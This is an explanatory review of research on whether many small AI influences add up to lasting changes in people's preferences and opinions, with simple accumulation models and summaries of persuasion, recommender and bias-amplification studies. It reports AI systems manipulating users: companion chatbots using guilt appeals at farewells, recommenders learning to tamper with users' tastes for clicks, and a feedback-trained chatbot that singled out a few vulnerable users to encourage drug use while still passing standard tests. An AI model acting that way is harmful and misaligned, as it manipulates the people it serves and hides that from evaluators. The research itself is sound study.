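# Cumulative preference drift from repeated small influences by AI systems

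## What preference drift is and how small influences could add up

Preference drift is a gradual change in a person's preferences or attitudes over many interactions. Tastes and opinions also drift without AI, as people age, change jobs and make new friends. Researchers study preference drift because AI systems now make choices, offer suggestions and answer questions for people many times a day, and each time could influence them slightly. A user can refuse or later undo almost any single influence. Researchers disagree about whether many of these influences together can still leave someone with very different preferences from those they would otherwise have had.

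Most of the dispute concerns three kinds of system. The first is the recommender system, which picks and orders the items in a feed of videos, songs, posts or products. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast content. The viewer can skip any one clip, but the worry is that after some months, longer material will stop holding their attention.

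A writing assistant suggests the next words as someone types, and the writer either accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. A slant in those suggestions hardly matters in a routine email. It may matter more when the writer is giving an opinion on the death penalty or on standardised tests in schools, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments on this, with 2,582 participants.

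Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support through conversation. When a user says it is time to go, the chatbot might reply, "You're leaving already?", and staying to answer takes the user a minute or two. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found guilt appeals, teasers and similar tactics in 37% of them.

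### Terms

A preference is a lasting tendency to rank, choose or value one thing over another, which excludes hunger and passing moods. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and the layers can change separately. For example, someone may watch more short clips every month and still value books as much as ever. An attitude here means a measured opinion on an issue, such as an answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Many experiments measure attitudes because a questionnaire can capture them in minutes. A change in a survey answer is weaker evidence of a changed preference than a change in what someone keeps choosing.

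Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state that would not normally have come about on its own. It helps to separate drift, the whole change whatever its cause, from the induced shift, the part due to the system. The induced shift is the difference between where the person's preferences ended up and the baseline, which is where they would have been without the system's influence. Suppose a listener's liking for jazz rises from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale during a year with a music recommender, and would have risen to 50 anyway. The drift is 15 points and the induced shift is 5. There can also be an induced shift without drift, if the recommender keeps supplying the same music to someone whose tastes would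 otherwise have changed.

Nobody observes the baseline directly, so experimenters estimate it from a control group randomly assigned to go without the influence. Designers of recommenders need another way to approximate it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose using the way a user's preferences would move if the recommender picked items at random. Kanwal and Tran think the right comparison depends on the setting, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. The same system can therefore show a large induced shift against one baseline and a small one against another. The size of the shift also doesn't determine whether anything is wrong with it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish between preference change, permissible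 preference change and outright manipulation.

Studies usually report shifts in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the group's average. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in SDs. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly adding arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when they fit the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, that takes a person from the middle of the group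 to a position beyond 64% of it. The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, which takes the same person past 51%.

The safeguard at issue is a per-interaction test, under which an influence is acceptable if it was easy to refuse and easy to undo in that one interaction. The rationale is that people who could freely have declined each step have no complaint about where the steps led. The skippable clip and the suggested sentence pass easily. The companion's reply is more doubtful because its guilt appeal makes leaving slightly harder, but the user can still close the app.

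*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which each reply is acceptable on its own but the overall pattern may still be troubling. A user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, however, the assistant keeps validating the same account and learns which explanations the user accepts. Li, Jiang and Liu present this as an illustration and do not claim that assistants generally behave this way.

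### Pushes and retention

A simple model shows what has to be true for small influences to add up. Each exposure pushes the person by a fixed amount, d (the letter has nothing to do with Cohen's d here). Between exposures some of the earlier shift wears off. The share still present when the next influence arrives is the retention, r. After one exposure the shift is d. By the next, only rd of it is left, and a fresh push makes the total d + rd. After n exposures the shift is

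d + rd + r²d + … + rⁿ⁻¹d = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

When nothing wears off, r equals 1 and the total is nd. The table shows the totals for a push of 1 point a week on a 100-point scale.

| Retention from week to week | Shift after 4 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 26 | 52 | none in the model |
| 99% | 3.9 | 23 | 41 | 100 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 10 | 10 |
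| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The weekly push is the same in every row. After a year, it produces a shift of 52 points at full retention, about 10 at 90% and 2 at 50%. Below full retention, the shift levels off at d/(1 − r), where the weekly loss equals the weekly push, so a second year of the same influence would add almost nothing. At 90% retention, for example, a shift of 10 points loses 1 point a week and the next push restores it.

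The per-interaction test can therefore miss the difference, because it assesses the push and how easily the person could have refused it, and those are identical whether the year ends at 2 points or at 52. Short studies can also miss it, because the top three rows of the table are within about half a point of one another after four weeks but more than 40 points apart after a year.

The formula also applies only if all the pushes point the same way. If each were equally likely to go up or down, the average shift would be zero. Even at full retention, the typical distance from the start after 52 one-point pushes would be about 7 points, the square root of 52. Also, n counts only the exposures that carry a push, which can be far fewer than the interactions. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the people assigned to covert persuasion held 92,308 sessions with the chatbot. Basic income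 came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per person among those whose version argued for it, and 1.8 among those whose version argued against it.

### When the push itself changes

Real pushes are unlikely to stay constant. They may weaken as the distance left to cover shrinks. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more as they meet them more often. Each item a person meets moves their taste towards it by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If someone starts 10 points away from the content on offer and the fraction is one tenth, the first exposure moves them 1 point, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. After 52 exposures they have moved just under 10 points.

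This is the same curve that a constant push with 90% retention produces, although here nothing wears off. The two cases differ only once the exposures stop. A shift that depends on weekly exposure then loses half its size in about seven weeks, while a taste that has moved close to the content stays there until something else moves it. Researchers therefore need to follow up after the exposures end to tell whether a curve flattened because earlier shifts were wearing off or because the taste was already close to the content.

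Other processes weaken or reverse the influence more directly. Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, in which a person's enjoyment returns to its usual level whatever the recommender shows. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues add habituation, where a stimulus has less effect as it is repeated, and active resistance, where people notice an attempt to change them and push back.

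A system that adapts to the changed user works in the opposite direction. The viewer who has come to like short clips slightly more clicks on them more often, and the recommender then shows more of them. Carroll and colleagues point out that training can reward such shifts. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content exists for them, so a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scores better if its users acquire those tastes. In their simulations, such a recommender drew users' preferences towards a single spot, and one that optimised only for the next click did so less. The simulated users followed a model of preference change that the researchers had chosen, so the result shows how the incentive operates but not how strongly real people respond.

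Conversation may make the feedback between user and system more direct. Li and colleagues note that a chatbot can write a new argument to meet the objection a user has just raised, while a feed can only choose among existing items. They call this a hypothesis about design and add that a later reply can also correct an earlier one.

Adaptation adds one term to the model. Suppose each push grows by k points for every point of shift present after the previous exposure. The sum then has the same form as before, with r + k in place of r. These values are invented, but they show how sensitive the outcome is to k. At 90% retention and with no adaptation, the year ends at 10 points. With k at 0.05, it ends at about 19. With k at 0.1, the adaptation exactly offsets the fading, and the total is back at 52. With k at 0.12, the shift speeds up and reaches 90 points by the end of the year. An influence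 that would otherwise fade can therefore build up if the system adapts to the person.

### Lasting shifts and growing shifts

Finding that a single shift in preference persists is different from finding that the shift grows with further exposure. The second finding concerns dose-response, meaning how the size of an effect changes with the number or strength of exposures.

In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a favourable picture and the rest a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. This is evidence that an effect can persist, but it doesn't show whether a second such conversation would have added to it. Their main experiment tracked attitudes week by week and found no clear rise, but it was a weak test of growth because each person had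 only two or three relevant conversations over eight weeks.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides clearer evidence of a shift that grows. Participants looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, and participants judged 49.9% of the sets that way before they interacted with the AI. Then, on each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer before seeing one from an AI system that leaned towards "sad". The share of their initial answers that were "sad" rose from 50.72% in the first block of trials to 61.44% in the last.

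The average change from the starting rate across all blocks was 6.4 percentage points (Cohen's d = 0.84). The effect size is large partly because participants differed little from one another, by about 8 points. The experiment shows that repeated small discrepancies can build up in people's judgement within a few hundred exposures. However, reading faces is a perceptual skill, and participants had reason to think the AI might be better at it, so tastes in films or views on taxation may not shift in the same way.

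### Where the views part

Psychologists were debating whether small effects accumulate before chatbots became part of the discussion. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, concluded that a correlation of .05 is very small for explaining a single event but could still have consequences "in the not-very-long run". A reply to this argument, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, uses a statistical illustration to show that small effects grow this way only under restrictive assumptions, and that a long-run effect can be smaller than the one first observed even when nobody habituates. It recommends measuring long-run effects over long periods.

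The argument has led to three positions on AI systems. The accumulation view holds that many small AI influences can add up to large long-term changes in what people want and think. The fading view holds that most small influences decay, cancel out or never reach people. The stepwise-choice view holds that drift is acceptable if the person could have freely refused every step.

The accumulation and fading views differ on quantities: how much of a shift survives until the next exposure, whether the fiftieth push is as strong as the first, how many pushes arrive, and whether systems adapt fast enough to make up for what is lost. They also differ on whether following a suggestion has an effect that merely seeing it does not, since people may come to like a thing more because they chose it. Someone who holds the stepwise-choice view could accept the highest figure in the table and still find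 nothing objectionable. Critics of that view can ask whether a person whose wants had already begun to shift could really refuse at each step, and whether the person at the start of the year or the one at the end should judge the result.

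## The case that small influences add up to large shifts

People who hold the accumulation view can grant that each influence is harmless by itself and still object that safety checks miss the combined effect. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency of people who assess AI to focus on vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs, and to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. An investigator can copy and inspect a bad output, but someone's gradual loss of interest in other points of view leaves no comparable record. Such harms are also hard to attribute to the AI, because a person who grows isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Li and colleagues conclude that finding no bad outputs in a sample doesn't establish that a system is safe for sustained use.

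Li and colleagues also expect later influences to differ from earlier ones. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, a request can carry more weight once the user trusts the system, and details the user disclosed for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. In the model of pushes and retention, these effects would make the fiftieth push stronger than the first. Li and colleagues present them as possibilities to test and note that repetition can equally help people learn or reach their own goals. The pushes can add up to a large shift only if something keeps them pointing the same way.

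### Rewards for making people easier to satisfy

Small influences may add up because of the score on which developers train a system. Suppose they judge a recommender by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting its users better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second route "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning that an algorithm causes a change in the distribution of its own inputs. The recommender might do this by altering what individual users like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict, which changes the audience without changing anyone's tastes. The score rewards both routes equally, so a system can end up changing what its users like or who they are, even though its developers wanted only better predictions.

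Whether a system takes the second route depends partly on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is responding to the long-run payoff they meant to exclude, much as a recommender might give up a click today for several next week.

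Ordinary training almost never produced cooperation. Cooperation emerged when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and spread. Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, produced the unwanted cooperation even without this addition. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An engineer who switched to a faster training method without changing the stated goal could therefore get a system that invests in changing its users.

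Krueger and colleagues then built a simple simulation of a news service. Showing simulated readers an article always raised their interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it moved readers' interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. When it was less accurate, population-based training moved readers less than ordinary training did. This suggests the problem could grow as systems improve. However, the researchers had built the effect on readers into the simulation, so the result can't show how easily real readers' interests change.

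Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that learn which sequence of recommendations earns the most clicks over time. They define such a recommender as exploiting user tampering if its strategy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user initially clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror them, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the others. The researchers added one rule for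 how opinions change, loosely based on findings that seeing a lot of opposing content can make people more partisan. Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles tends to rise, up to a ceiling of 75%. Left-wing articles affect right-wing users in the same way.

A rough calculation shows why tampering gets more clicks under this rule. The strong-left user has a 40% chance of clicking on each left-wing article, so thirty of them would get about 12 clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises that chance by a tenth. If the recommender shows seven right-wing articles first, they get less than one click, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the ceiling. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

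The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran it 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what they liked. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, despite the poor response, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom the rule didn't affect, got articles that suited their starting tastes. The recommender repeated the pattern with four users who weren't included in its training.

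Every one of those articles would have passed a per-interaction test, and the second quarter might even have looked like an effort at balance. But a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. It is somewhat reassuring that tampering gained so little, yet retraining repeatedly produced it. How far this carries over to real feeds depends on how well the simulation's invented rule matches real readers, who would have to become more partisan quickly enough to make up for the clicks lost along the way.

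Training chatbots on users' ratings creates a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In a setting modelled on therapy, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give that encouragement within a few rounds of training. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, it learned to recognise them from cues about their background and treated everyone else normally. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is evidence about training, not about whether people's preferences move.

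The closest evidence from people comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. The incentive account predicts that these effects will appear together, but it also requires the change in opinion to have caused some of the extra engagement. The algorithm may instead have chosen posts that people found engaging and that happened to lean conservative. So far, these simulations have shown a system earning more because it changed its users, but the human data have not.

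### Choices that shape the next choice

Shifts could also build up in a system with no long-run goal. Communication researchers describe reinforcing spirals, a concept Li and colleagues take from Michael Slater. People choose what to watch or read partly because of their existing interests. What they see then changes those interests a little, and the changed interests guide the next choice. A recommender also learns from each choice and adjusts what it offers next. If someone watches two videos about home renovation because the feed happened to offer them, the system records an interest and offers more, and by the tenth video the person may have become interested in the subject.

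If this is right, clicks are poor evidence of what a person independently wants. Li and colleagues point out that repeated selection may reflect an original preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both, and so may the next question a user asks a chatbot. An assistant also gets richer information than a feed does. Users tell it why a suggestion was unwelcome or what they are afraid of, and if memory is on, a mistaken guess about them can carry over between sessions. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, adds that the assistant's earlier replies stay in the conversation and are used to generate later ones, so the user's latest message has less and less influence on the answer. Yao's account is conceptual and includes no measurements.

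The X experiment documents one round of this feedback loop in people using a feed. According to Nature Asia, users on the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts. Those follows stay in place after the algorithm is switched off, so they continue to shape what users see. This may explain why moving people off the algorithmic feed did not produce a comparable shift back, and why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little political effect from switching the algorithm off. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those earlier studies couldn't rule out that previous exposure had already shaped users' views.

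This is encouraging evidence of high retention for the accumulation view. It is weaker evidence of growth, because surveys before and after seven weeks can't show whether the shift was still increasing at the end or had happened in the first few days. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Brady and colleagues in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. Feedback therefore affects people too, although this finding concerns what they express rather than how angry they feel.

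Spirals don't always escalate. Friends, events and boredom all interfere, and the data a recommender gathers can correct its picture of a user as well as distort it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a 2026 report of a field experiment, attributes part of its findings to such a correction, after an intervention gave the system new evidence of what users liked. Users can also push back, but only if they notice that their opinions have moved. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less whenever they find that their opinion has moved too far from where it began. If the recommendations are far enough from the person's original opinion, clicking falls towards zero and the recommender's direct influence disappears.

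Feedback can also keep people's values from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a person whose assistant keeps a running estimate of their values. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. Those values move a fraction α of the way back towards the estimate, because the person relies on an assistant that acts on it. They also move a fraction w of the way towards the values that would suit the person's present circumstances.

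In the simplest case, with no friends or random changes of mind, let circumstances change by a steady amount v per step. Without the assistant, the person trails behind by v/w. With it, the gap settles at

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

If the assistant updates its estimate at the same rate as it pulls people, the gap doubles. If it updates at a tenth of that rate, the gap becomes eleven times as wide. The assistant's influence here makes people change less than they otherwise would. In the model, people also keep using the assistant as long as it matches them, even when both have fallen behind. However, the gap stops growing at a fixed size, and there are no human data yet from which to estimate α.

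### Biases that grow between people and machines

The spiral does not explain where the first push comes from. It could start as a slight human bias that an AI system learns, exaggerates and passes back to people. Glickman and Sharot tested this with the face-judging task, in which participants drifted towards "sad" over 300 trials with an AI that had learned its bias from people.

First, 50 participants each judged 100 sets of faces. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, when 50% would have been right. Most of this small bias came from the first block of trials, when they answered "sad" 57% of the time, and it faded with practice. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on all 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, the network answered "sad" 65% of the time.

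To find out why the bias had grown, the researchers trained the network again on artificial answers. When the answers were correct except for a 3% tilt towards "sad", the network reproduced the 3% tilt. When the answers were random with the same tilt, it called every set sad. If the answers are almost unrelated to the pictures, a learner will be right most often by always guessing the more common answer. Amplification should therefore be worst where human judgements are noisy.

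New participants then worked with a partner whose answers came either from the network or from people who had learned from the first group's answers. Those people passed the bias on without enlarging it, answering "sad" 55% of the time. The researchers also swapped the labels for some participants, so that they believed an AI was a person or the reverse. Each condition had 50 participants.

| Partner's answers came from | Participants believed it was | Average rise in "sad" answers (percentage points) | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
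|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | a person | 3.9 | 17% |
| people | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| people | a person | 0.9 (no clear change) | 11% |

The rise was in participants' initial answers, so copying can't explain it. The label strongly affected how often participants changed their answers in the moment. How much bias they absorbed over time depended on both the label and the answers they saw, which were more consistently slanted when they came from the network.

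In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots was heading right. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, 50 people overestimated by an average of 5 points across five blocks, and their error grew by about a point per block. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate in much the same gradual way. In the main version of the task, participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. This is a problem for any defence that depends on users noticing their own drift.

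The third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of financial managers. Participants viewed line-ups of six people of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man in 32% of trials before seeing the generated pictures and in 38% after brief exposure to them. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

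More recent work reports similar effects with language models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reviews studies in which models exaggerated biases in their training data. It also reviews hiring experiments in which people paired with a moderately biased model matched its racial preferences almost exactly.

Amplification is thus the best supported of these mechanisms in people, but Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of what they call a snowball effect. The network learned from one group, and a second group learned from the network. They did not retrain it on the second group's answers to see whether the bias grew again. A network that stays fixed also limits the shift, since people who learn from it have no reason to become more biased than it is. The researchers leave open whether the bias lasts after the interaction ends. The results on dots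 and jobs, like those on faces, also may not carry over to tastes.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what would happen if the loop kept running. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from each person's opinion with weight λ₁, and each person gives weight λ₂ to what the AI reports back. People treat the report as independent evidence although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. With N − 1 people, everyone eventually reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or below, but if it is above 1, they are certain not to, however much evidence they collect. For 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1.

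The threshold resembles the point in the earlier model where adaptation exactly offsets fading. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, so a large group alone doesn't guarantee a problem, and that fact-checking counteracts the loop. They also simulated the loop by having 100 copies of a language model debate four contested topics through a shared adviser. The copies converged on an extreme position every time. Their evidence from real chat logs is mixed. Groups that include people may be less prone to this than groups of machines. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which stories lost diversity when only AI systems revised them, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary results in which mixed networks ended up less polarised.

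### Small shifts across many people

According to the argument from scale, small changes in individuals can matter when many people change. Li and colleagues write that modest effects may become consequential when they "extend across large populations", and Glickman and Sharot make the same point about temporary effects. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, which is next to nothing for one person. But if opinions follow a bell curve and 10 million people shift by that amount, about 136,000 of them cross from one side of the midpoint to the other, which could settle a close referendum. Fewer people would cross a more extreme threshold, but the group beyond it would grow by a larger proportion. For example, the group more than two SDs from the average in the direction of the shift would grow by about 8%.

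Small influences can add up across a population even if they don't accumulate in any individual. A shift that stops growing after the first week still matters if millions of people have it on the day of a vote. The per-interaction test misses this kind of shift for a different reason than it misses accumulation in individuals, which is that no single user has lost anything worth complaining about.

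The argument requires the shifts to point the same way. A recommender that nudges each user further towards their own tastes might leave the overall spread of opinion unchanged. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite a model by Lanzetti and colleagues in which recommendations influence every individual, yet the population's distribution of opinions can stay the same. Qiu and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than feeds to push everyone in one direction, because developers still train them mostly on the pooled preferences of all users. Personalised feeds can also push users in a common direction, as the conservative shift on X shows. They can also make a population more alike while each person's choices become more varied, a pattern that *Social Physics* (2026) calls the diversity paradox. For example, if a recommender introduces everyone to the same twenty new artists, each listener's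 range widens while the range across all listeners shrinks.

Even a small shift in preferences matters when it affects nearly everyone, but that reach also makes it hard to detect. *Social Physics* notes that systems such as recommenders and writing assistants often reach whole populations, leaving no untreated group for comparison.

A small average effect can also hide large changes in a few people. An average shift of 0.034 SD could mean that everyone moved imperceptibly, or that one person in a hundred moved by 3.4 SD and the rest did not move. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little or no difference for the rest. The chatbot that learned to single out 2% of its simulated users would also produce a small average effect. To conclude that no individual has drifted far, a reader would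 need to see the distribution of individual changes.

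## The case that small influences mostly fade or cancel out

The argument that small influences mostly fade is that their effect shrinks at several stages, and these reductions multiply. If few influences reach people, few of those affect them, and most of the effect wears off, a chatbot that persuades people in an experiment may still change very little in its users' lives.

### Reaching people and moving them

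In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process in which a person receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to chatbots. The share of people a message persuades is the share who receive it multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it. Most experiments measure only the second share, because they pay participants to have the conversation.

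Researchers ran adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The adverts reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user typed at least two statements. In the researchers' own survey experiment, a conversation about immigration raised support for one policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. If the conversations from the adverts were equally persuasive, the campaign would have won over three or four of the 8,253 users. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, therefore treats getting someone's attention as harder than persuading them.

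The difficulty of being heard matters most to outsiders who want to reach strangers. A writing assistant or a companion app already has its user's attention, though it may not get a chance to influence them on a particular topic. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people whom Velez and colleagues assigned to a covertly persuasive chatbot. But some slants don't depend on the topic. A feed that favours short clips does so whatever the subject, so this difficulty protects its users much less.

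People can also resist at the second step by arguing back, though they may do this less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion with a language model, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed their partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, argued less, and ended up more persuaded. In the immigration experiment, however, it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human, perhaps because people care enough about immigration to defend their view against anyone.

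### How quickly shifts wear off

The strongest evidence for fading comes from a study that followed participants for much longer than earlier studies, which had stopped at one or two months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, try to change people's minds about British policy questions. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

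In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants gave their opinions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate study, an AI fundraiser raised the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity by 21 percentage points, but the effect was no longer detectable when the same people received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

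The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but the pattern is clear. They point out that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear. That could still explain some of the immediate 12.9-point shift. If so, the real shift was smaller to begin with, and a larger share of it has survived than these figures indicate.

The push-and-retention model shows what such fading would mean for repeated conversations. This is an illustration, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not make the calculation themselves. Suppose the same share of a shift disappears every month. A shift that falls from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, the median gap in the follow-up, then keeps about 83% of its size from one month to the next. With an equally strong conversation every month, the total would level off at

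12.9/(1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points.

An influence that almost vanishes within a year can therefore still build up to a very large shift if something renews it every month. The estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which would put the ceiling between 44 and 101.

Real people could not all move that far, since someone who starts at 40 on a 100-point scale can move up by at most 60 points. The result depends heavily on how the later conversations compare with the first.

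| Effect of each later monthly conversation | Shift levels off at |
|---|---|
| As strong as the first (12.9 points) | 74 points |
| Covers the same share of the remaining distance as the first did, for someone who starts at 40 | 37 points |
| Only restores what has faded since the last one | 12.9 points |
| A tenth as strong as the first | 7.4 points |

The effect fades identically in every row. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound it, and research on repeated messages is also relevant to that question.

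It is also doubtful that shifts in opinion fade at a constant rate. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale in five weeks, a loss of 43%. At that rate, less than 1% of a shift would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% did. The two experiments covered different issues in different countries, but the comparison suggests that shifts fade quickly at first and more slowly later.

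In an extreme version of this pattern, 11 of the 12.9 points would disappear within a month and the other 1.9 would be permanent. After twelve equally strong monthly conversations, the shift would be about 34 points, roughly half of what steady fading would give by then. But it would keep rising by 1.9 points a month until the person reached the end of the scale.

The weakness and rarity of everyday influences therefore support the fading view better than fading alone does. If a covertly persuasive chatbot moved its users by 0.034 SD every eight weeks, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and users retained 83% of the accumulated shift each month, the total would not exceed about 0.11 SD.

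### Shifts that did not fade in two weeks

Some experiments have found little or no fading, though over much shorter periods. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of these acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

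When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though this condition had usable data for only 26 people. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them.

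After subtracting the control condition, the shift towards leniency was 0.47 points at both the second and third ratings. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks because their standardised effect sizes increased, but the ratings don't establish that. Neither group's change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant, and ratings in the control condition fell slightly too. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared by the follow-up.

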